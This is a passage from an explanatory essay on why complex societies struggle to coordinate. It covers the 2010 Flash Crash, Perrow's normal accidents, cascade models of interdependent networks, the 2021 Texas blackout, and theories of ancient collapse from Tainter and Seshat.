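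NECSI, Bar-Yam's research institute, nevertheless concludes that many governments and corporations are failing because their tasks have become too complex, and that society needs distributed organisations instead. His later work with Siegenfeld supports a more balanced conclusion. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a version of Ashby's law for several scales at once. They pair each part of a system with the conditions that part must respond to. If every part can respond differently to each of its own conditions, then

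C(system, n) ≥ C(environment, n) at every scale n

where C is the complexity at that scale. A national education policy that is identical everywhere fails this test if towns have different needs. A country whose cities each set their own trade policy fails it too, because trade calls for a joint response. In the table above, the group that copies its leader can't deal with eleven unrelated local problems. The freer group can, but it can't make two separate decisions that all seven must carry out together. Whether a society needs more central control or less therefore depends on the problem.

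Meeting the condition at every scale doesn't guarantee success, because people can still choose the wrong response. The mathematics can therefore only rule arrangements out. It also doesn't specify how the parts coordinate, whether through orders, prices or habit.

### Steering without seeing everything

Leaders don't have to deal with every disturbance themselves. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues that a large structure can avoid responding to small disturbances, as a surface does with individual raindrops, and that a rough description may be enough to deal with large ones. A central bank can raise interest rates without knowing which families will put off buying a car. Bar-Yam agrees that someone in charge of collective behaviour doesn't need to know what each person is doing, as long as others turn general orders into specific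 ones.

Averages can hide a problem until it is large. A city's average water use may look normal while one district has no water.

Leaders can also proceed without a full plan. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody facing a complicated problem can follow the textbook method of ranking their values, listing all the options and working out the consequences of each. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, see what happens and adjust. They can agree on a policy without agreeing on why. Lindblom noted that liberals and conservatives in Congress both supported extending old-age insurance, for different reasons. He also expected that if one agency overlooked an interest, someone elsewhere would defend it.

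Muddling through, or changing policy in small steps, works best when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that it suits only societies whose present policies are tolerable and whose problems change slowly. A government facing a new disease may have no policy to adjust, and small steps may not be enough.

The British management consultant Stafford Beer, who wrote *Brain of the Firm* (1972), tried to design organisations that didn't depend on one person's overview. He thought any lasting organisation needs five functions: doing the work, coordinating the workers, managing resources, looking ahead, and remembering its purpose. A review in Project Syndicate repeats a comparison with an Elton John cover band, where these functions belong respectively to the musicians, the conductor, the tour manager, the artistic director and Elton John.

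In Beer's model, such organisations sit inside each other. A workshop has all five functions, and so do the factory that contains it and the company that owns the factory. Each level passes up only the problems it can't settle, so nobody needs a complete picture. Salvador Allende's government in Chile hired Beer in 1971 to build a system of this kind for its nationalised industries. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the project's telex network to find out where goods were short and which lorries were still running. That was useful, but the coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could see how well the full design worked.

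A society can therefore be steered even if no single mind understands it. But a single centre will struggle with problems that are both large and linked across many domains in complicated ways. In an epidemic, for example, closing schools may slow the disease but keep nurses at home with their children, which leaves hospitals short of staff. Neither the education ministry nor the health ministry can settle this alone, and a president can't work through hundreds of such links. The ministries have to deal with each other directly, and they need some way to enforce their agreements. One way to organise this is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping decision-making centres share the work.

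### When nobody can answer for a decision

Delegation requires someone to decide which problems go up to the next level, and a problem that fits no category may never reach anyone who can solve it. The economist Dan Davies calls such failures "accountability sinks" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). Project Syndicate's reviewer describes these as places where things are clearly going wrong but there is nobody to blame, and where the system can't detect or correct the problem.

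One of Davies's cases took place at Schiphol airport in 1999, when 440 squirrels arrived from Beijing on the way to Athens without the right papers. Dutch rules didn't allow them in, and the airline, KLM, couldn't send them back. The agriculture ministry ordered KLM to destroy them, and KLM staff put them through an industrial shredder. After a public outcry, KLM apologised but maintained that it had formally acted correctly.

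Probably nobody had decided that shredding hundreds of healthy squirrels was a good policy. Officials who didn't have to see the squirrels had written a general rule about animals without papers, and the airport staff who applied it couldn't change it. In Ashby's terms, the staff had one response for every shipment without papers, and no way to ask for another.

Rules like this also have benefits, because a customs officer who can make exceptions out of kindness can also make them for a bribe, and equal treatment often requires officials to ignore their feelings about a case. A better arrangement would keep the rule but give staff someone to call when it produces an absurd result, and make that person accountable for the decision. Davies wants to revive Beer's approach to management, with strong feedback between the people who make decisions and the people who are affected by them. The Project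 Syndicate review praises his diagnosis but complains that he offers little practical help. His cases show how accountability can disappear, but not how often it does or whether this has become more common.

### Control also has to be fast enough

Chin and colleagues count speed as part of a controller's variety because even a good decision can come too late. If contamination in a water supply doubles every two days, it will grow 128-fold in the two weeks a council takes to test the water, meet and act. Late action can also make things worse. Because shower water takes a while to warm up, people adjusting an unfamiliar shower often turn the tap too far and scald themselves.

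On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account of this "Flash Crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day, and buyers were scarce. The report focuses on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a computer program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to get through its first 75,000 contracts.

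High-frequency traders, whose computers trade rapidly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts and then began to sell them. Their trading raised the volume, which the fund's program used as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, so it sold faster. But the traders were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, which CNNMoney (2010) equated to a temporary loss of $1 trillion.

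At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), told the Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and that after trading resumed it stabilised and then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The recovery may have had other causes too, but officials could not have met and decided to stop trading that quickly. The exchange could act within the second because people had decided in advance when trading should stop.

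In the market for individual shares, many trading firms' computers also paused so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause was sensible, but the firms didn't coordinate them, and together they removed many of the remaining buyers. Some shares sold for a penny while others went for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

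In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, head of the market data firm Nanex, disputes the official account that the fund's program was the cause. He instead blames a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds. On either account, prices moved faster than people could react.

Before the crash, the SEC explains, an exchange could halt trading in a share while other markets could keep trading it. Under the new rules described in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2011), all American markets paused trading in a share if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. But a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause. A later SEC *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, which prevents trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for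 five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in a day to 7%, 13% and 20%.

The regulators worked much more slowly than the market.

| Event | Time since the crash |
|---|---|
| Preliminary report | 12 days |
| First pauses for individual shares | 5 weeks |
| Full report | 5 months |
| SEC approves price bands | 25 months |
| Price bands begin | 35 months |

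Five weeks is quick for a regulator, and it helped that the crash had been dramatic and the remedy was fairly simple. Technology often changes faster than the law, which legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the "pacing problem". In 1986, for example, the US Congress let investigators read emails without a warrant if the messages had been on a provider's server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and most people downloaded their messages, so old ones on a server looked abandoned. Within twenty years, people were keeping years of private letters there. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the constitution required a warrant anyway.

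Some delay is useful because it gives regulators time to learn. They introduced the first trading pauses soon after the Flash Crash, but errors could trigger them. The replacement took longer and fixed this. Delay does more harm when the damage that builds up in the meantime can't be undone. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May, but there is no equivalent way to reverse three years of pollution in an aquifer.

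## How does a failure in one domain spread to others?

Slow responses do the most harm when one fault can cause another before anyone steps in. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He called serious accidents "normal" in some systems because the design makes them happen sooner or later, however well people run the system.

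Perrow looked for two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where there is so little slack between parts that a change in one affects another before anyone can intervene. The Flash Crash had both. Systems with only one of them are easier to manage. Workers on an assembly line can see which machine has stopped, and a university can carry on for months with a badly run department.

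| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line | Dam, power grid |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear plant |

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the controls had signaled the valve to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly small, but nobody had trained for the combination.

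Perrow thought no organisation could manage such a system well, because its complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate, while its tight coupling requires drilled responses and central command. He also doubted that more safety equipment would help much. A backup adds parts that can interact, staff may assume that someone else is checking, and managers may use the extra margin to run the system harder.

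Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They found that officers on American aircraft carriers gave the orders in quiet periods, but when aircraft were landing in quick succession, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews rehearsed constantly and could report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. An organisation can therefore switch quickly between centralised and decentralised control, which Perrow had thought nearly impossible.

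The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the safety record of the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found many close calls, and the organisations had often failed to learn from them. He sided mostly with Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because a clean record may reflect skill or luck, and Perrow's followers can always say that a system without an accident just hasn't had one yet.

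For a whole society, the more important limitation is that an aircraft carrier has one crew, one budget and one chain of command. A gas company and a power company share none of these, so good practice inside each company doesn't ensure that they handle the connection between them well.

### Two networks that need each other

Perrow's categories don't indicate how large a shock a system can take, but physicists have tried to calculate this for simplified networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) considers two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and each fails if the other does. A station or computer (a "node") also fails if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network.

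Suppose some stations fail at random. Their computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers and their stations then stop, which cuts off more stations. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this as a feedback process in which failure passes back and forth between the networks until the networks reach a steady state.

For a single random network, the final state follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial shock, P the share still working at the end, and k the average number of links per node. A node works if it survives the shock and has at least one link to the working cluster. On average it has kP such links, and in a large random network the chance of having none is e^(−kP). So

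P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With two networks, a node needs a working connection in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. The second condition multiplies by the same factor again:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

To find where the pair collapses, write x for kP and rearrange:

pk = x / (1 − e^(−x))²

The right-hand side is large when x is very small or very large, and it has a minimum in between. Setting its slope to zero gives e^x = 1 + 2x, so x is about 1.2564 and the right-hand side is about 2.4554. If pk is smaller than this, no positive x solves the equation and the only remaining solution is P = 0, so the pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k. For a single network the right-hand side is x/(1 − e^(−x)), which falls towards 1 as x shrinks to zero, so the threshold is only 1/k.

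If each node has four links on average (k = 4), the two equations give thresholds of about 0.61 for the pair of networks and 0.25 for a single network.

| Share surviving the shock | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the interdependent pair drops from about a third of its nodes working to none after a slightly larger shock. This happens because a node in the pair needs two connections at once. When few nodes are left, halving the working share halves a node's chance of one connection but cuts its chance of both to about a quarter of what it was, so a small working cluster can't sustain itself.

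The collapse can also seem to be ending when it isn't. For k = 4, with 60% of nodes surviving the shock, the working share drops to 53% and then 43%. The losses then slow until each round removes only about 1.5 percentage points, with roughly 30% of nodes still working. But they speed up again, and no working nodes are left after about fifteen rounds. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows the same pattern in simulations with 128,000 nodes, where a long plateau comes before a sudden drop.

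### How much depends on the assumptions

This result depends largely on the model's assumption that every node fails at once without its partner and has no backup. Havlin and colleagues also review simulations in which only some nodes need a partner, as when some computers have emergency generators. The pair of networks still collapsed abruptly when 80% of nodes were dependent, but it declined smoothly, much like a single network, when only 10% were.

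Adding more networks shows how severe the assumption is. *Robustness of a Network of Networks* (2010) extends the equation to n networks by replacing the square with the power n. With k = 4, a system of two networks collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes, a system of three after losing 23%, and a system of five after losing less than 5%. A system of six couldn't work even without a shock. Modern societies have more than six interdependent domains and work on most days, so their dependence must be looser than the model assumes or their connections more numerous.

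A network with a few highly connected hubs usually withstands random failures, because most failures miss the hubs. Buldyrev and colleagues found that such networks become more fragile than others when they depend on each other and their nodes are paired at random, since a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner. But *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (2010) reports that when partners have the same number of links, more variation in the number of links per node makes the pair of networks more robust. Engineers who know which nodes matter most can therefore improve on random pairing.

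The model also leaves out repair crews and operators who can decide what to disconnect. Its best-known illustration is the Italian blackout of September 2003. Havlin and colleagues present a map on which one failed power station brings down more than half the system through the computers that control it. The map shows a run of the model that assumes each computer depended on the nearest station. European grid investigators traced the actual blackout to overloaded power lines from Switzerland, the first of which failed after contact with a tree. The model shows that dependence between networks can produce sudden collapse, but it can't establish that a particular blackout happened this way.

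### When connections help

A connection between networks can also be helpful. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies networks that share a load, using a "sandpile" model in which grains of sand, representing load, land on nodes at random. A node with more grains than it can hold topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn.

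One study linked two networks of 2,000 nodes each and counted how often a cascade toppled more than half of one network. Raising the share of linked nodes from almost zero to about 7.5% reduced the chance of such a cascade by about 70%, because the second network usually absorbed the extra load without sending it back. With many more links, large cascades became more common again, partly because they could now spread from one network to the other. Each new link also raised the capacity of the nodes it joined, so the system carried more load that could later spill over in a cascade.

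The number of links that is best for one network isn't best for everybody. Brummitt and colleagues found that adding links between two networks made the largest cascades across both combined modestly larger and small cascades more common. When one network had more capacity than the other, the weaker one was safest with links at about 5% of nodes and the stronger one at about 30%, so their owners couldn't both have the safest number.

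They also ran the model on maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which had only eight links between them. Doubling the links reduced the largest cascades within one of the grids. The model simulates sand rather than electricity, so its exact percentages shouldn't guide anyone building a power line, but the general point seems sound. It is dangerous for a system to need a neighbour to function at all, but often useful for it to be able to borrow from one, and the same cable can create both the dependence and the ability to borrow.

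### Texas, February 2021

Texas's gas and electricity systems depended too heavily on each other, and its grid was too weakly connected to those of other states. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. It covers Texas and neighbouring parts of the south-central United States from 8 to 20 February.

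Forecasters had warned of an Arctic front since early February. Gas wells began to freeze around the 7th, and ice stopped wind turbines over the following days. On the evening of Sunday the 14th, heaters across the state pushed demand on the Texas grid to a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW). From about 10 p.m., power plants failed in quick succession, mostly because instruments, pipes and valves had frozen.

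The grid operator, ERCOT, had to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second. American grids run at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). If customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. In Texas, many plants would disconnect to protect their equipment if the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. This would have removed about 17,000 MW more generation and could have blacked out the whole grid. In the early hours of Monday, ERCOT told local power companies to cut off customers in larger and larger blocks.

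| Time on 15 February | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | ERCOT declares an energy emergency |
| 1:20 a.m. | ERCOT orders the first 1,000 MW of cuts |
| 1:45 a.m. | It orders another 1,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | It orders another 3,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | Frequency falls below 59.4 Hz and the timer starts |
| 1:54 a.m. | Frequency reaches its lowest point, 59.304 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW; frequency rises above 59.4 Hz |
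| 2:00 a.m. | It orders another 2,000 MW, for a total of 10,500 MW |

The frequency was below the limit for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, almost half the time available. FERC and NERC call this the most dangerous period in ERCOT's history.

From Monday morning to Wednesday afternoon, an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, equal to nearly half of the record winter demand. Power cuts peaked at 20,000 MW on Monday evening. Power companies had planned to rotate the cuts so that no one would be without electricity for long, but the cuts were too large, because the companies had to spare hospitals and police stations and were also supposed to reserve a quarter of demand for automatic emergency cuts. Some homes had no power for four days.

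More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and FERC and NERC cite a count of at least 210 deaths, most of them linked to the outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and illnesses that the cold made worse. The failure spread to the water supply because pipes burst and pumps lost power, and officials told more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

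### How gas and electricity disabled each other

Many Texas power plants burn gas, and the wells, processing plants and pipelines that supply it need electricity. At the worst point, gas production in Texas was 70% below its January average. With less gas, the power plants generated less electricity, so ERCOT ordered power cuts, some of which switched off gas facilities that supplied the plants.

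The power cuts reduced the gas supply because nobody had put the necessary information together. ERCOT decided how much demand to cut, but local power companies chose which circuits to switch off. These companies had lists of critical customers whose power they should avoid cutting, but most of the gas production and processing facilities in the inquiry's survey weren't on them. The state form for requesting this protection excluded "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. FERC and NERC report that ERCOT hadn't anticipated that the cuts would reduce the gas supply.

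Power companies could have prevented some of the damage by contacting gas companies. In the neighbouring grid to the north, run by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), two power companies did this during the storm. They either left the gas facilities connected or checked that the facilities had their own generators.

The loop made the disaster worse, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Freezing and other weather problems accounted for 58% of the fall in gas production across the affected area. Loss of power accounted for between a fifth and a quarter, including outages from lines the storm brought down, which FERC and NERC couldn't separate from the deliberate cuts. But they found that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems were affected before ERCOT cut anyone's power.

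Much of the damage therefore came from the same cold hitting wells, wind turbines and power plants at once, not from a cascade. Better communication between the gas and power companies wouldn't have kept valves from freezing, but FERC and NERC calculate that protecting wind turbine blades and the most vulnerable instruments from ice could have reduced the generating capacity affected in ERCOT's area by 67%.

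Plant owners knew about this risk. A cold spell in 2011 had also forced blackouts in Texas, and federal investigators had recommended winter precautions afterwards. Yet more than 40% of the owners and operators questioned in ERCOT's area and the southern region of another grid operator, MISO, said they hadn't adopted specific recommendations from that inquiry or from later guidelines. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with fuel-related outages had contracts that guaranteed both their gas and its transport. Going without these protections saved owners money in ordinary winters but left their customers with much of the risk.

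Perrow placed power grids among the systems with fairly simple interactions. That may be right for a grid on its own, but Texas shows how a link to another domain can make it complex. The case may also support the research on aircraft carriers, since ERCOT's operators made a series of drastic decisions within minutes and saved the grid. But they couldn't use their skill on a dependency they didn't know about.

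The state legislature responded in June 2021 with a law that set up a council for the gas and electricity industries and a committee to map the electricity supply chain. It ordered the separate state agencies that regulate gas and electricity to agree on which gas facilities count as critical. The law also addresses incentives by requiring power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather and letting regulators inspect them.

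### What would make a disaster global

The same front hit the two neighbouring grids, SPP and MISO, but their blackouts were much shorter. At the peak, they imported nearly 13,000 MW from areas further east, where the weather was milder, while ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW. Stronger connections might have helped Texas, much as the second network absorbs load in the sandpile model. But FERC and NERC note that more imports to ERCOT would probably have left less power for SPP and MISO.

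After a regional disaster, unharmed regions can send power, food, fuel and repair crews, but a global disaster might leave no unharmed region to help. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a disaster could develop. It defines a polycrisis as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. The paper distinguishes slow stresses, which make a system fragile, from the sudden trigger that starts a crisis. It describes three ways crises can become entangled: several systems can share a stress, a crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another, or two crises can make each other worse. All three happened on a small scale in Texas, where cold affected both gas and power, power cuts stopped water pumps, and the gas and power systems disabled each other.

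A crisis can spread worldwide without becoming a catastrophe. The financial crisis of 2008 spread from American mortgages to banks on several continents, and millions of people lost their jobs as a result. But power stations, farms and water plants still worked, and central banks could lend the currency that banking systems in other countries needed. A global catastrophe would have to disrupt the supply of things people can't do without, for longer than their reserves would last.

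Governments can also reduce the help available to other countries by restricting exports. When rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters limited sales to protect their own people. Each decision made sense domestically, but together they helped to triple the world price within months. This was a coordination failure, since most of the countries involved still had rice. If harvests were poor on several continents, the same behaviour could turn a shortage into a famine in the countries that import most of their food.

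A disaster can also become much larger when it damages the means of recovery. Engineers need working power plants and communications to restart a grid after a total blackout, and manufacturers can take years to deliver a large transformer. A region that loses a few transformers can borrow spares, but if many countries lost theirs at the same time, for example in a severe solar storm, they would compete for the same few factories, which also need electricity.

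In *Responding to complexity in socio-economic systems* (2015), the physicist Dirk Helbing recommends building systems from nearly decomposable units, like Hora's watches, so that a failure in one unit is less likely to reach the others. He also recommends more diversity, so that some units keep working when others fail, and more local control. He expects central control to become less effective as the world becomes more connected, because complexity grows faster than the data and computing power available to manage it.

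This advice only partly fits the sandpile results, since cutting every link would also cut off help. A sensible design would let regions trade and borrow in normal times but also disconnect and still meet basic needs. Helbing goes further and proposes a worldwide network of sensors and digital assistants to help people coordinate. If every domain relied on that network, it would become a shared point of failure.

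Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a global cascade is. Helbing attributes problems as different as traffic jams, financial collapse and war to cascades, a claim too broad to test. The polycrisis literature explains the mechanisms more carefully but is still mostly conceptual, and critics complain that "polycrisis" can describe almost any bad decade. Regional disasters like the one in Texas provide much better evidence about how domains fail together, but they can't show what would happen if no region were left to help.

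## Have past societies collapsed because coordination failed?

Ancient history offers many more cases of breakdown than modern power grids do, but the evidence about each is much thinner. Archaeologists usually say that a society has collapsed when it loses much of its complexity within a few decades. This definition comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose book *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) shaped the field. Complexity here covers a society's size, the number and variety of its specialised roles, and the arrangements that make those roles work together. After a collapse there are fewer officials and specialists, less trade between regions, and less building and record-keeping.

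Collapse in this sense is a political event. It doesn't have to kill anyone, and a state can survive even when many of its people die.

| Place and time | What happened to the political order | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Western Roman Empire, 5th century | The central government, its taxes and its paid army disappeared | Most stayed where they were, but the city of Rome lost most of its population |
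| Southern Maya lowlands, about 750–950 | Divine kingship ended and most large cities emptied | Many died or moved away; millions of people speak Mayan languages today |
| Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, 12th century | A regional centre with huge stone buildings lost its role | Most left; Pueblo peoples today count them among their ancestors |
| England, 1348–1350 | The kingdom survived the Black Death | Between a third and a half died |

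### When complexity costs more than it returns

Tainter argued that societies become more complex to solve problems. A kingdom that faces raids hires soldiers, then tax collectors to pay the soldiers, then inspectors to watch the tax collectors. Each addition needs food and labour every year. People also tend to use the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same resources. For example, a society that builds canals waters its best land first and later has to dig through rock to extend them.

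Suppose each layer of administration costs 6 units of grain a year, and n layers together bring a benefit of 30√n units.

| Layers | Benefit | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 9 | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| 16 | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| 25 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

A society with 16 layers has no more surplus than a society with one. A seventeenth layer would use 6 units and add only about 3.7. At 25 layers there is no surplus, so a bad harvest leaves the state unable to pay its officials. Tainter concluded that collapse can then save money, because people give up arrangements that take more from them than they provide. Rulers rarely cut back in time, partly because many people depend on each layer for their income and partly because a state that disarms alone may lose its land to a neighbour.

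His main example is Rome, where conquest at first paid for itself. After Roman armies seized the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the Senate stopped collecting the direct tax on citizens. Acquiring Pergamon, a rich kingdom in what is now Turkey, doubled the state's income from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquests in the east raised it to 340 million. But Rome could plunder each treasury only once and then had to garrison the new province every year. By the first century AD, the remaining neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering or too strong to beat. Emperors then had to cover their costs mainly from taxes on each year's harvest, which left little for emergencies.

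They met the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins. The approximate figures below for the main silver coins vary with the method of analysis, and newer tests suggest that Nero's cut was deeper than shown.

| Date | Share of silver |
|---|---|
| Before AD 64 | 98% |
| AD 64, under Nero | 93% |
| About 180 | 75% |
| About 200 | 50% |
| About 270 | Under 5% |

By about AD 200, the silver in one old coin was enough for nearly two new ones. Using less silver let emperors pay soldiers without raising taxes, but prices rose later as a result. In the second century, a modius of wheat (about nine litres) cost half a denarius. The emperor Diocletian's price edict of 301 set the legal maximum at 100 denarii, 200 times as much.

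Diocletian and his successors restored order with a larger army, more officials and heavier taxes, and they tied many farmers and tradesmen to their fathers' occupations. The orator Themistius claimed in the 360s that taxes had doubled in forty years. As the western government lost provinces in the fifth century, it also lost their taxes and could pay fewer soldiers to defend the rest. The Vandals took Carthage, the centre of the west's richest tax region, in 439. The general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476. Tainter points out that some peasants had welcomed the invaders because they no longer had to support the empire.

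The coins and prices fit this account well, but other evidence fits less well. Archaeological surveys have found busy, prosperous villages in fourth-century Syria and North Africa, so taxes can't have ruined farmers everywhere. The eastern half of the empire had much the same institutions and lasted for centuries longer. Tainter answers that the east was richer, and that it simplified its government in the seventh century after losing its best provinces. That may be right, but nobody can measure the return on employing Roman officials, and once any society has failed, it is easy to conclude that it had spent more than the benefits justified.

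Tainter's account is also not mainly about coordination failure. The late Roman government coordinated well enough to take more from a countryside under strain. But this coordination had come to require a lot of resources, and the government had no reserves left when the invasions came.

### When a group outgrows its way of deciding

Archaeologists who study information have developed a theory closer to coordination failure. Johnson (1982), in *Organizational structure and scalar stress*, argued that decisions become harder as more people take part, and that groups tend to subdivide at about six members. Six people form 15 pairs who might disagree or misunderstand each other, and 36 people form 630. If the 36 divide into six groups of six, each with one spokesperson, the number of pairs falls to 105, with 15 inside each group and 15 among the spokespeople.

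Johnson distinguished two ways for a group to make decisions. In a "sequential" hierarchy, families reach their own decisions first and then settle matters with other families, without a permanent ruler. In a "simultaneous" hierarchy, a few people hold lasting authority over everyone else. A group that does neither may split, which has few drawbacks if there is empty land nearby. Early farming villages probably split often.

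Larger societies tend to be more complex. Johnson cites a study of 25 societies in which those with bigger settlements had more specialised crafts and more elaborate organisation, and a study of 46 single communities that found a similar pattern. These correlations can't show whether size forced people to organise or better organisation let more people live together. Six is also only a rough guide, because an extended family that decides as a group counts as a single member.

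In *Social Sustainability, Past and Future* (2019), the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw applies similar reasoning to whole civilisations. He thinks a society survives by exchanging organisation for energy and materials. A town, for example, provides laws, protection and skilled work in exchange for food and timber. People have to process enough information to sustain this exchange, and a method that works for a society of one size fails when the size changes.

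Members of a small band can all talk to each other and correct each other's mistakes, but people in a larger society rely on a hierarchy and can't check what they hear from it. When the hierarchy becomes overloaded, as in Bar-Yam's bottleneck at the top, people bypass it by contacting each other directly, and their rulers then know even less. Cities and states combine hierarchies with markets and other networks that have no centre. These networks usually need writing because the people in them rarely meet. A society that has outgrown its way of coordinating must reorganise or break up.

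Western Europe after Rome is one of van der Leeuw's examples. Between 600 and 1000, people lost much craft knowledge, long-distance trade almost vanished, and at one point the whole city of Arles fitted inside its Roman arena. Only the Church kept up some writing and bookkeeping. The Byzantine east decentralised and preserved more. From about 1000, local lords in the west rebuilt small hierarchies, and by 1400 merchants had linked towns across the continent in a network that no lord controlled.

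This is a plausible description of what people lost and regained, but it doesn't establish why they lost it. Van der Leeuw can't observe information processing directly, so he estimates it from population, trade, transport and the size of territories. All of these would shrink after a collapse, whatever its cause. In Greece, palace officials kept accounts on clay tablets until fires destroyed most of the palaces around 1200 BC, and writing then disappeared for about four centuries. The scribes had worked only for the palaces, so the loss of writing looks like a result of the collapse rather than a cause.

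### Testing the idea on hundreds of societies

The Seshat database records over 1,500 features of past societies, mostly century by century, from the first farmers to just before industrialisation. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) used it to study how societies' size and information processing developed together. The sample had 414 observations of 285 polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) in 30 regions.

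They worked with 51 of the features, which earlier researchers had combined into nine measures. Four concerned scale: a polity's population, its territory, the population of its capital, and its number of levels of authority. The other five were government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to turn the nine measures into a few composite scores. The first score, which rises when all nine measures rise, accounted for 77% of the variation. The second, which accounted for only 6%, rises with writing, money and texts and falls with territory and population, so it shows which of these two groups is growing faster.

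Shin and colleagues found that as the first score, overall complexity, rose, the average second score fell, then rose, then fell again. They infer that polities first grow mainly in size, then mainly in their ability to handle information and transactions, and then in size again. They call the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold.

Kohler, Bird and Wolpert (2022), in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, report that example polities near the Scale Threshold averaged about 48,000 people, with a median of 22,750. Those near the Information Threshold averaged about 300,000, with a median of 87,000. Iceland was near the Scale Threshold in the year 1000, more than a century before its people wrote down their laws. The Kansai region of Japan passed the Information Threshold between about 400 and 500, and by 600 it had a national treasury, Chinese-style script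 and a much larger territory.

If growth does depend on information processing, a society that grows too large for its records might become unstable. Shin and colleagues suggest that this could explain collapses without an obvious outside cause, but they consider Seshat too small to test the idea. Their study is about growth and contains no direct evidence that poor information processing caused any collapse. In an article on the later work, *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022), the researchers call the thresholds tentative. They plan to look for counter-examples and to examine whether mismatches between size and information use affect how well societies do.

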